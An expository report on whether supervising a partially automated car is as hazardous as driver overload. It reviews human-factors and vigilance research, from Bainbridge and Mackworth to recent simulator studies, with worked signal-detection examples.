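# Is monitoring an automated car as hazardous as being overloaded with driving tasks?

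## The argument and the terms it uses

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to step in. Researchers call this watching "monitoring." Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have warned that monitoring is itself risky. Some consider it as dangerous as the more familiar problem of having more to do at the wheel than one can attend to.

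Suppose a car with such a system switched on has held its lane and its distance for forty minutes on a motorway at 60 mph. Beyond a long bend, a van has broken down in the lane ahead. The system does not detect it, so it neither sounds a warning nor brakes. The car covers about 27 metres every second, so if the van comes into view 150 metres away, the driver has about five and a half seconds before impact. Hard braking needs the last 50 metres or so, which leaves less than four seconds to see the van, realise that the car is not slowing, and get a foot to the pedal. A driver steering by hand would have the same amount of time. The dispute is over whether forty minutes of watching makes a person less able to react within it. In 2024, Ford cars running the company's BlueCruise system struck stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes.

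SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. This report mainly concerns Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 is partial automation, as in the car above. Level 3, conditional automation, lets the driver look away under set conditions but may ask for a takeover, the driver's return to manual control. At Level 2, the driver cannot count on such a request. In this literature, an automation failure is any situation that the system does not handle safely, so the term covers both a broken sensor and the van that the system did not register.

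### Workload, overload and underload

Mental workload is the share of a person's attention that a task demands, as Young and Stanton define it in *Attention and automation*. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on health at work, likewise sorts jobs into underload, fitting load and overload by comparing their demands with a person's resources.

Overload occurs when tasks demand more attention than the driver has, so the driver neglects something. Harm from underload is harder to explain, because an easy task leaves the driver with spare attention, which should help. For underload to do harm, the low demand must cause attention and readiness to decline. Malleable attentional resources theory, for example, holds that the supply of attention shrinks to match the demands of an easy task.

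Researchers measure workload with ratings, a second task, or body signals such as heart rate. An early car study, Young and Stanton's *Automotive automation* (1997), used the first two. In a driving simulator at Southampton, 30 people followed a car at 70 mph for ten minutes at a time. They drove once by hand, once with adaptive cruise control (which maintains speed and distance from the car ahead), once with automatic steering, and once with both systems. During each drive they solved puzzles about rotated stick figures whenever they had attention to spare, and afterward they rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

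| Who did what | Workload rating (higher = more load) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Driver did everything | 63.3 | 106 |
| Car controlled speed and distance | 61.4 | 114 |
| Car steered | 35.4 | 179 |
| Car did both | 19.6 | 215 |

Steering, then, accounted for most of the workload, and cruise control alone made no reliable difference. But these drives did not test how drivers handled failures. A rating of 19.6 measures how much the drivers felt they were doing, not how much they would have had to do to respond to a stopped van.

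### The argument in steps

Different authors put the argument differently, but it comes down to this:

1. Automation removes the control tasks, steering and speed, that used to occupy the driver.
2. Monitoring remains. The driver must watch both the road and the system.
3. People watch poorly for events that hardly ever happen, and the better the system, the rarer its failures.
4. When a failure does come, the need to act comes suddenly. The driver has to notice, understand and take control within seconds.
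5. So relieving drivers of work can replace one hazard, too much to do, with another, too little.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The fourth step complicates the contrast in the fifth, because an underloaded driver may become overloaded when the automation fails. Young and Stanton described the driver as facing "an explosion of demand".

Mark Young, by then a rail accident inspector, describes a London Underground incident that illustrates this argument in *Automation and mental workload*, a briefing for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). In September 2018, after a long, repetitive stretch of work, the operator of a train that drove itself between stations had to deal with a door fault. Under time pressure, the operator bypassed the door interlock, probably without realising that doors were open. The train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open and reached 62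 km/h, but nobody was hurt. Young concludes that underload is "just as bad for human performance as overload". The incident makes it believable that underload can impair performance, but one incident cannot show that underload is as bad as overload.

### The case for taking work away

The opposing case starts from the same limits on attention. A driver in heavy traffic has to steer, keep a gap, read signs, find the way and look out for pedestrians at the same time. Stanton and Marsden set out this case in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996) before criticising it. A driver who attends to a device in the cabin may not notice that they are closing on the car in front. Drivers stop talking when traffic gets difficult, which suggests they have little attention to spare. Stanton and Marsden took 27 errors from earlier research on drivers, from missing a motorway exit to failing to see a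 pedestrian step out, and found a technical fix for each. The fix for "only half an eye on the road" was a fully automated driving system. They said the evidence was unequivocal that overload degrades performance.

If that is right, a car that steers and keeps its distance should leave the driver more attention for hazards. It also adds a second safeguard, because a system that brakes for nine out of ten stopped vehicles does so whether or not the driver is looking. Evidence from aviation is also somewhat encouraging. Young and Stanton's review cites a 1996 report that automated flight decks are statistically safer than conventional ones.

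Stanton and Marsden replied that overload is uncommon, not that it is harmless, and that there was little evidence of drivers coming near it "in all but exceptional circumstances". Whether automation helps therefore depends largely on when it is running. At a crowded, confusing junction it might take over work that the driver could not manage, but on an empty motorway it takes over work that was no trouble, so the driver gets bored without much relief. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance for road designers from the World Road Association (PIARC), says that automation may be a useful way to avoid overload, but that too much of it leaves the user bored.

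### From control rooms to cars

The argument was first made about factories and power stations. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was mainly about process plants, where operators sat in a control room and took over when the automatic controls could not cope. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, narrow this to a solution that makes the problem bigger, and apply it to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

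Bainbridge's central irony is that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones. The operator must monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and a takeover is likely to come when the process is behaving strangely, so the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over from a machine in a hurry has no time to do this.

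Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible" and that an alarm had to do it, which raised the question of who would notice when the alarm failed. She called the monitoring job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

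Two points in her paper deserve more notice than they usually get. The half-hour limit applies to watching a dial that never moves, so it may not carry over to watching a road full of traffic. She also reported evidence for the other side. In one pair of results, people controlled a simple system better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, and she inferred that automatic help is best used when workload is high.

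Stanton and Marsden used aviation to extend the worry to cars. They argued that automation had come quickly to routine cruising, where pilots already had little to do, and had made them bored. They also argued that in busy phases such as landing, it had given pilots more information to process. They expected the same pattern in cars, with drivers losing their skills and relying too heavily on systems that usually worked.

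A year later, Young and Stanton compared underload with overload in a single sentence, writing that underload is "at least as serious an issue as overload". They treated this as a premise and cited two chapters from 1993, one by Karel Brookhuis and one by Robert Schlegel. In their later review they credited Schlegel again, along with a 1978 work by Leplat. Kalsbeek (1974) had already paired the two in writing about planning industrial work, and gave conveyor belts as a source of mental underload. Kalsbeek made the more modest claim that excessive underload "as well as overload" can damage health and performance. It is much easier to show that both do harm than that they do equal harm, and the 1997 experiment could not show equal harm because it had no overloaded drivers.

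Young and Stanton had some evidence of danger. In an earlier experiment at Southampton, a third of drivers hit the car in front when their adaptive cruise control failed to detect it braking. They also cited a 1995 study by Lena Nilsson in which cars collided as they approached a stationary queue, a situation that resembles the example of the van beyond the bend. Drivers using adaptive cruise control were involved in 80 per cent of those collisions. Nilsson, however, blamed what drivers expected the system to do, not a change in workload or alertness. Drivers who trust a system to brake may wait too long to brake themselves, even when they are alert.

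Partly automated cars were on sale by 2016. Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) warned in *The challenges of partially automated driving* that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. Norman (2016), in an essay introducing the paper, traced the point back to Bainbridge. He wrote that a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what, and that a car at 60 mph travels about 900 feet in that time. Airline pilots can take minutes because they are miles above the ground. He thought the legal requirement that drivers stay ready to take over was "very misguided".

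Stanton called this arrangement "the worst of all worlds" some 35 years after Bainbridge, in *Thematic Issue*, an editorial for a journal's special issue on driving automation. The driver has to monitor the car, cannot keep doing so for long, and is not free to do anything else. Stanton also wrote that monitoring can demand more than manual driving "if performed properly", but he cited many studies in which automation reduced drivers' workload. Both can be true only if many of the drivers in those studies were not monitoring properly.

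### What twelve researchers said

One source on how widely specialists share this view is *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017), which reports interviews with 12 human factors scientists in April and May 2015. Each scientist had more than ten years in the field, and the interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The scientists then revised the written accounts of their own views.

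They broadly agreed that a system could be unsafe if it takes over the driving but still requires people to supervise and step in. Marieke Martens took the strongest position, saying "I do not believe in SAE Level 2". She argued that drivers cannot attend to the road and the automation for long periods. Brookhuis said that people "notoriously get bad marks" at such tasks. Klaus Bengler thought constant monitoring was unrealistic and suggested working out how long a driver could safely look away. Bart van Arem was more optimistic, expecting supervised automation on some public roads within ten years, and wanted research into keeping the driver alert.

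Stanton's editorial reports that all 12 agreed on the challenge of monitoring. This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it sounds, because all 12 also co-wrote the paper, nine of them belonged to the same European research project, and the 12 included Stanton and Brookhuis. Their statements support the third step of the argument, that people monitor badly, but none compares monitoring with overload. Kyriakidis and colleagues were uneasy about how familiar the statements sounded. They quote a 1951 report on air traffic control that called men "on the whole, … poor monitors", and ask whether their field has made little progress or has been right all along.

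### Three meanings of "as hazardous"

The comparison with overload can mean three things, and its defenders do not always say which they have in mind.

The claim that monitoring is as hazardous as overload may mean that a driver who is monitoring misses as many hazards, or reacts as late, as a driver with too much to do. An experiment can test this by putting the same stopped van in front of both groups of drivers. The early Southampton failure study did not make this comparison, because every driver in it used adaptive cruise control. Simulator experiments also have to make failures far more common than they are on the road in order to measure anything, but the rarity of failures is supposed to be what makes monitoring hard.

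The claim may also mean that monitoring is itself a form of overload, as Stanton's remark about monitoring "performed properly" partly suggests. Workload ratings, second tasks and body signals can help assess this, provided that someone also checks where the driver is looking. Without that check, a low score is ambiguous, because the job may be easy or the driver may have stopped doing it. A high score would not show that monitoring is hazardous, because plenty of tiring work is safe.

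The meaning of "hazardous" that matters most to the public is crashes per mile. Testing the claim in this sense requires comparing the crash rate with the system on to the rate for manual driving on similar roads. Comparing monitoring with overload would also require knowing when the manual drivers were overloaded, which ordinary mileage figures don't record. Investigators can establish how a particular collision happened, but not how often such collisions happen, because they don't study drives that end without incident.

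Drivers who monitor an automated car can be worse at detecting hazards than overloaded drivers and still crash less often. Suppose that monitoring drivers miss half of the hazards their system fails to handle, while overloaded drivers, who have no automation, miss one hazard in ten. The monitoring drivers are five times as likely to miss a hazard that they need to notice, but they will crash less often if the system handles more than four-fifths of hazards by itself.

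## Why watching might be too easy, or too hard

People who watch for rare events get worse at it over time. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s but still disagree about the cause. Some think watching is so easy that attention fades or wanders, while others think it is so hard that it wears the watcher out. This matters for the comparison with overload, because a monitoring driver suffers from having too little to do only if watching is easy.

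### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar. The operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he built a laboratory version of the job. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred. Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

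*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies study of tank crews, reports that accuracy in a two-hour watching task fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories. Observers caught roughly 67 to 85 per cent of the signals at the start and 50 to 75 per cent at the end, 80 minutes or more later. So they were missing many signals near the start, before they had much time to tire or get bored.

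Mackworth also found that a break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. He had another group listen for a telephone call while they watched. The call came after an hour, with a message to try harder. Waiting for it made these observers worse overall, but they caught far more skips once it had come.

Watching a motorway may be harder than watching the clock in one way and easier in another. Clock watchers had a skip to find every couple of minutes. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of experiments on monitoring drivers, cites an analysis of one automated car that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is once in two and a half to four hours. People detect rare signals less reliably than common ones, so the clock results may overstate how well drivers would do. On the other hand, a broken-down van is large and stays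 where it is, whereas a skip is over in a moment. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, expected no decline for signals that remain in view. In the laboratory, lengthening a signal makes it easier to detect, up to about four seconds. The van beyond the bend falls between a brief signal and a lasting one, because it stays in view but leaves the driver less than four seconds to act.

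### Too little to do

McWilliams and Ward illustrate underload with an upside-down U curve that plots performance against demand. People perform best when demand is moderate. They can't keep up when demand is too high, and they disengage when it is too low.

The usual explanation is arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, trace arousal to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that supplies nearly all of the cortex's noradrenaline. The brain distinguishes relevant things from irrelevant ones best when these cells fire at a moderate background rate. If the rate is too low or too high, the person is easily distracted. In a simulator study they cite, drivers monitored a car that controlled its own speed and steering. Over the session, their pupils shrank, they reported more mind-wandering,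 and their reactions to an occasional odd tone tended to slow.

The curve is hard to test because nobody knows in advance where the peak lies for a given driver on a given road, so researchers can explain a poor result afterwards by placing it on either slope. An experimenter could still find evidence against the curve by raising demand in small steps from almost nothing, if detection never improved. The curve may also have made the comparison with overload seem better supported than it is. Its two ends are usually drawn at about the same height, which makes underload look as bad as overload, but only measurement could establish those heights.

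Many theories of attention assume a fixed capacity. To explain how too little work could impair a driver, Young and Stanton proposed malleable attentional resources theory, in which capacity can shrink during an easy drive. On this account, when the system misses the van after forty minutes of easy driving, the driver has to meet a sudden demand with reduced capacity.

Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, tested the idea in a driving simulator. They again used four levels of automation and a second task, but this time they also recorded eye movements to measure how long each driver looked at the second task. They divided the number of correct answers by that time and used the result, correct answers per second of looking, as their index of capacity.

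Suppose a driver steering by hand looks at the second task for 100 seconds and gets 50 answers right. With the car in control, the same driver looks for 300 seconds and gets 100 right. The driver has done more in total, but the rate has dropped from one correct answer every two seconds to one every three. If capacity were fixed, automation should have freed more time for the second task without changing that rate.

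Workload fell at some levels of automation, and the index of capacity fell with it. Young and Stanton concluded that the data fully supported the theory. The experiment was a real test of the theory, because an index that stayed constant as workload fell would have counted against it.

The inference from a lower rate to a smaller capacity is shakier. A busy driver can glance at a puzzle and keep solving it while looking at the road. That thinking time doesn't count as looking time, which inflates the rate for manual driving. A driver with nothing else to do can think while staring at the puzzle and has no reason to hurry. Both would lower the rate even if the driver's capacity stayed the same. Paying drivers for quick answers would help separate the explanations, since a driver who sped up at once must have had the capacity all along.

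The 1997 drivers solved the most puzzles when the car did everything, so they had more attention to spare even if their capacity had shrunk. The shrinkage is dangerous only if capacity grows back too slowly when the van appears. Neither the puzzles nor the eye recordings measured how fast it grows back.

Mind-wandering is a simpler explanation, because a driver's capacity can stay the same but be used for other thoughts. McWilliams and Ward write that after a monotonous stretch, attention may turn inward to thoughts unrelated to the road, perhaps partly to ward off boredom. Drivers report more such thoughts after automated drives than after manual ones. If mind-wandering is the full explanation, misses should cluster when drivers' minds wander, and drivers who stay focused on the road should do as well in the fortieth minute as in the first. An equal decline in drivers who stayed focused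 would refute it.

Some evidence links mind-wandering to poor monitoring. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a 2024 brain stimulation study, cites work in which people who reported more mindlessness were worse at spotting infrequent targets. But people who know they did badly may also be more willing to say that their minds wandered.

### Too much to do

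Early arousal theories treated monitoring as undemanding, so they struggled to explain why people kept reporting that it was effortful, tiring and stressful. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) counts this as a failure of those theories, though it allows that mind-wandering accounts can avoid the problem.

Resource theory attributes the difficulty of watching to the effort it takes. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed research on types of watching task, perceived workload, brain measures of demand, and stress in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), and reached the conclusion stated in the title. An observer has to keep deciding whether the latest event was a signal, and each decision draws on a limited supply of mental resources. Because the task never lets up, the supply drains faster than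 it refills, as *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) explains in its account of the theory. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the supply consists of specific executive processing resources, not a general store of willpower.

The best evidence for this view concerns the events between signals. In many experiments, the observer watches a stream of harmless events, such as dim flashes, and must pick out the occasional brighter one. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that performance declines more steeply when the harmless flashes come quickly. Observers also do worse with a fast stream when the chance that any given flash is a signal stays the same. Irregular timing worsens performance too, because observers can no longer rest between flashes. If boredom were the cause, faster or less regular flashes should improve performance.

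Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the mindlessness account against the effort account with two watching tasks. Detection declined in both, and people rated both as equally high in workload and stress. Grier and colleagues attributed such failures to a loss of processing resources rather than low arousal.

Studies of automated driving challenge resource theory, however. McWilliams and Ward found that, in several of the studies they reviewed, drivers often rated their workload lower after an automated drive than after a manual one. A defender of the theory can reply that many of those drivers had stopped monitoring properly. Mackworth's observers had nothing to do except watch, whereas a driver can neglect monitoring for miles without anything happening. Greenlee's simulator experiments and workload measurements on public roads are both relevant to this conflict.

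A more basic objection is that nobody has said what the resource is. Chong and Baldwin point out that the brain's energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working or resting, and that local blood flow changes by 5 per cent at most. They still accept that watching puts a strain on the brain, but suggest that the strain builds up in the connections between brain cells. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (2020) objects instead that depletion does not explain why undemanding watching leads to mind-wandering.

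Mackworth's own results support different theories in much the same way. Full recovery after half an hour's rest fits the idea of a resource that refills. Sudden improvement after a telephone call doesn't fit that idea, unless the observers had been holding some of the resource back.

Making the watching task more complicated has had mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Jerison in which people watched three displays at once and got worse from the first signal. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues found that a small increase in mental demand helped, but a larger one brought the decline back. Together, these results look rather like the upside-down U, but nobody can say beforehand where its peak will be.

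### What exactly gets worse

A person can fail to report a signal because they can no longer tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory distinguishes these causes by counting false alarms along with correct detections. If both fall, the observer has become more cautious. If correct detections fall while false alarms hold steady or rise, the observer has lost some sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from their surroundings.

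Klein and Feltmate recount how the evidence on this has shifted back and forth. By 1977, reviewers thought that most of the decline was caution. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues objected that false alarms in many modern tasks are already too close to zero to fall further, so growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. Newer methods also identify lapses, when the person doesn't respond to anything. When researchers applied one of these methods to a large earlier data set, lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

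Observers may become cautious because they begin by expecting too many signals and then adjust as they learn how rare signals are. This explanation involves neither boredom nor exhaustion. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for it. A driver who has gone forty minutes without a failure has correctly learned that failures are rare, and may then need a little longer to believe that the car is not slowing for the van. Nilsson explained the collisions with stationary queues in much the same way.

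People may also shift their attention from watching to whatever seems more useful or rewarding, which is called the opportunity-cost account. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, worked out what each theory predicts when a person does two things at once. Performance should suffer most from overload when events come quickly, and from underload when they come slowly. If people are shifting attention between tasks according to their value, one task should improve as the other gets worse. In two experiments, 123 people tracked a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, particularly when signals came quickly, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three accounts helped explain the results. But participants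 had two active tasks throughout, so the result applies more to a busy driver than to one sitting in a car that drives itself.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory is enough. They are probably right, but that doesn't much help a car designer, who needs to know which cause matters most on a quiet motorway.

### Fatigue and complacency

Driving researchers distinguish between passive and active fatigue. Passive fatigue comes from having too little to do, as on a monotonous road, and appears as gradual disengagement. Active fatigue comes from having too much to do for too long, as in heavy traffic or when managing a second task. *Analysis of Neurophysiological Correlates of Mental Fatigue* (2025) defines them in roughly these terms, and both differ from the sleepiness that follows a bad night. *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing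 Simulated Driving Paradigms* (2026) also warns against treating driving fatigue as one condition.

Researchers disagree about which theory explains passive fatigue. Chong and Baldwin match passive fatigue to underload theory and active fatigue to overload theory, in which case the theories could both be true, either of different drivers or of the same driver on different roads. McWilliams and Ward instead define passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by an undemanding task, because even an easy task takes effort to stay with. Under their definition, "underload" describes the drive, but the fatigue comes from the mechanism proposed by overload theory.

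Complacency, by contrast, means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants, and even a rested, alert driver can do it from the first minute. A driver who has watched the system brake correctly two hundred times may tacitly decide to spend the next five seconds on a phone. According to Klein and Feltmate, Jerison and Pickett emphasised a similar decision in 1963, the observer's choice of whether to attend to the display. Chong and Baldwin link complacency in drivers to overestimating what the system can do.

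If complacency is the problem, performance should depend on what the driver has seen the system do, and hardly at all on the length of the drive. It should change after one frightening system failure but not after a rest. Eye recordings can help distinguish the possible causes. If a driver looks straight at the van and fails to react, a bad choice about where to look can't be the reason, and a driver absorbed in a phone may be wide awake.

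Calling someone complacent also requires a standard for how much checking is enough. The time available in an emergency limits how much a driver can safely look away much more tightly than the failure rate does. Even if the system needs help only once in 200 miles, a driver in the van example who looks away for four seconds at the wrong moment has used up all the available time.

### If watching is hard work

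If resource theory is right, a driver may start with enough attention for monitoring but no longer have enough forty minutes later. That driver is overloaded by definition, even though nothing on the road has changed. The comparison is then between two causes of overload, prolonged watching and a sudden increase in driving tasks, rather than between too little to do and too much, as in the original claim.

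The practical worry remains, because a driver worn out by watching may miss the van just as a bored driver may. But resource theory doesn't show that the two routes are equally dangerous. It explains why performance falls, but doesn't predict how far it falls on a real road, and neither does malleable resources theory.

The two theories even agree about the moment when the van appears, because in both of them demand then exceeds supply. They differ over the forty minutes before it. Malleable resources theory has the supply shrinking because the driver did not use it, while resource theory has it running down because the driver did. Their advice to designers therefore conflicts. These are the effects one would expect if each account were the whole truth:

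| Account | Give the driver a light extra task | Let the driver stop watching for ten minutes | Show the driver how the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malleable resources | Helps, by keeping capacity up | Harms, unless something else occupies the driver | Little effect |
| Mind-wandering | Helps, if it keeps thoughts on the road | Helps for a while, by breaking the monotony | Little lasting effect |
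| Resource theory | Harms, by draining the supply faster | Helps, by letting the supply recover | Little effect |
| Complacency | Little effect, or harms by drawing the eyes away | Little effect | Helps |

Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, tried something close to the first remedy. They had 56 BMW employees take two simulated motorway rides with conditional automation. On one ride, the driver watched letters change on a tablet every 10 to 15 seconds and touched the screen whenever a "p" appeared. On the other, the driver answered quiz questions. After 25 minutes the car signalled the driver to take over, either because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

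The letters made people sleepy, by their own ratings and by how much their eyelids drooped, and the quiz did not. But drivers were not reliably faster to take over after the quiz. For the accident they took 3.14 seconds on average after the quiz and 2.65 after the letters, and for the sensor failure they took 2.31 and 2.47. Neither difference was reliable, and one driver crashed after each task.

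Jarosch and colleagues suspect that longer rides would have shown an effect. Their drivers also received an alert when they needed to act, which can rouse a drowsy driver but is not guaranteed in partial automation.

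## Simulator experiments on watching for automation failures

Two experiments by the same team come closest to repeating Mackworth's clock test in a car. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports the first, in which people watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. Their detection rate fell steeply as the drive went on, and they took longer to respond to the hazards they did detect. Afterwards they rated the task as demanding and distressing, and said it was hard to stay engaged.

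That result is consistent with almost any theory of vigilance, so the team ran a second experiment to find out whether the drivers had been given too little to do or too much.

### Parked cars in the fog

For the second experiment, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2019), in *Effects of Demands on Hazard Detection Performance*, recruited 60 student drivers with an average age just under 20. Each sat in a simulated car that kept its lane at 60 mph on a straight, foggy country road. Most of the grey cars at the junctions had stopped safely, but 5.33 per cent stuck out about 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect these, so drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The fog hid each car until it was 53 metres away, and the simulator removed it 325 milliseconds later.

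The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 15. Two groups saw a parked car every two seconds, and the other two saw one every four seconds. At each pace, the cars alternated between left and right for one group, while the other group could not predict the side. As with the streams of flashes in older experiments, more frequent cars should improve monitoring if the problem is boredom and worsen it if the problem is exhaustion.

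Drivers did not do better on the busier drives, catching fewer dangerous cars when the cars came quickly and also when they could not predict the side. All four groups got worse over time. The drop from the first ten minutes to the last was largest, at about 20 per cent, with fast and unpredictable cars, and smallest, at about 6 per cent, with slow and predictable ones. Even in the first ten minutes, the best detection rate was only close to 88 per cent, according to Rice University, where DeLucia then worked.

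Nearly all of the decline in detection rate came between the first and second ten-minute periods, and the rate then stayed roughly level. This suggests that a driver who meets a broken-down van after forty minutes is not much more likely to miss it than one who meets it after fifteen.

Workload ratings were well above the midpoint of the scale, with high scores for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Distress rose in every group. Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload probably caused the decline.

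### Hits, false alarms and what they can show

That conclusion relies on signal detection theory, which separates growing caution from lost sensitivity. Here a hit is a press for a dangerous car, and a false alarm is a press for a safe one. The theory assumes that each car gives the driver an impression of how far it sticks out, and that the driver presses whenever this impression passes some threshold. Impressions vary, so a few safe cars seem to stick out further than a few dangerous ones.

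Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions given by dangerous and safe cars, relative to how much impressions vary. Response bias is where the driver sets the threshold, and a more cautious driver sets it higher.

If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity has a simple formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. In an example with invented numbers, two drivers start out identical, and both go from catching 88 in every 100 dangerous cars to catching 76 by the end of the drive.

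| Invented example | Hits per 100 dangerous cars | False alarms per 1,000 safe cars | d′ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both drivers, first ten minutes | 88 | 50 | 2.82 | 0.954 |
| Driver A, last ten minutes | 76 | 17 | 2.83 | 0.933 |
| Driver B, last ten minutes | 76 | 50 | 2.35 | 0.920 |

Driver A can still tell dangerous cars from safe ones as well as ever and has only become more reluctant to press, while Driver B has become worse at telling them apart. Their hits are the same, so we can distinguish them only by their false alarms.

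In the 2018 experiment, hits fell while false alarms stayed level, which is driver B's pattern. In 2019 false alarms fell as well, which looks more like driver A. Greenlee and colleagues calculated both sensitivity and bias, and found that sensitivity had declined and drivers had become more reluctant to respond. The shift in bias was clearer, with time on the road accounting for about 17 per cent of the relevant variation in bias but only 6 per cent of the variation in sensitivity.

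They sensibly suggested that the bias arose from the practice drive, where one car in ten was dangerous, so drivers may have started the real drive expecting too many dangerous cars and then adjusted. They argued that this could not explain the loss of sensitivity, which was their main evidence that drivers were running out of attention.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because of the index they used. They measured sensitivity with A′, which runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and does not assume bell curves. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is:

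A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ 4H(1 − F)

In the last column of the example, driver A's d′ has not dropped, but A′ has dropped by 0.021, about three-fifths as far as driver B's. So if the bell-curve model is roughly right, a strong shift toward reluctance can by itself produce some apparent loss of sensitivity. This may explain some of the 2019 decline.

Rare false alarms also make the sensitivity index noisy. In the slow groups, a driver passed 142 safe cars in each ten-minute period. Driver A, at the final false-alarm rate, would press for two or three of them. Two extra presses would make a driver whose sensitivity had not declined appear to have clearly lost some. Averaging over many drivers reduces this noise but does not remove the bias in the index. Thomson and colleagues made low false-alarm rates central to their criticism of the whole literature. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in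 *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that Thomson's analyses did not capture how changes in bias and sensitivity can appear within the theory.

Lapses are harder to rule out. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a drive in a partially automated car. An oncoming car passed about every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 crossed the centre line. Participants detected 98.7 per cent of these crossings in the first quarter of the drive and 93.8 per cent in the last. The false alarm rate fell from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent, a change too small to be reliable. A′, a measure of how well participants distinguished crossing cars from the rest, also declined.

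A viewer whose eyesight and judgement stayed intact, but who paid no attention to one car in twenty, would produce almost the same figures. Multiplying the opening rates by 0.95 gives 93.8 per cent hits and 2.5 per cent false alarms. Hits and false alarms alone therefore can't show whether a person sees every car a little less clearly or sees most cars clearly and a few not at all.

Researchers can distinguish a loss of sensitivity from lapses of attention by varying how obvious the signal is. Someone who has become less sensitive will still catch the most obvious signals, while someone whose attention has lapsed will miss even those. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, an experiment with 356 people, used this method on a task similar to judging parked cars. Participants watched pairs of marks appear 40 times a minute against a flickering background and reported any pair whose marks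 were too far apart. The researchers chose the pace and background to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but they found decisive evidence against any such loss, along with more lapses and more reluctance to respond.

*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people, supported the same conclusion, as did *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026). However, none of the three studies involved driving.

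Even a proven loss of sensitivity would not show whether overload or underload caused it. Mishler and Chen point out that mind-wandering can leave too little attention for a demanding task, so a bored driver may lose sensitivity just as a worn-out one would.

### Did the drivers have too much to do?

The best evidence for overload in the 2019 experiment is therefore the effect of pace and predictability rather than the signal detection measures. Drivers with slow, predictable cars should have been the most bored, but they performed best. Engagement also fell reliably only in the two fast groups, although a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the groups.

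But resource theory predicts more specifically that a harder watching task should bring a steeper decline. The declines of 20 and 6 per cent are in the right order, but the differences in decline between groups were not statistically reliable. Greenlee and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the experiment may have been too small to detect them, which is plausible with 15 drivers in each group. The experiment did establish that drivers do worse throughout when the task is harder, but that would also be true of many tasks that aren't exhausting.

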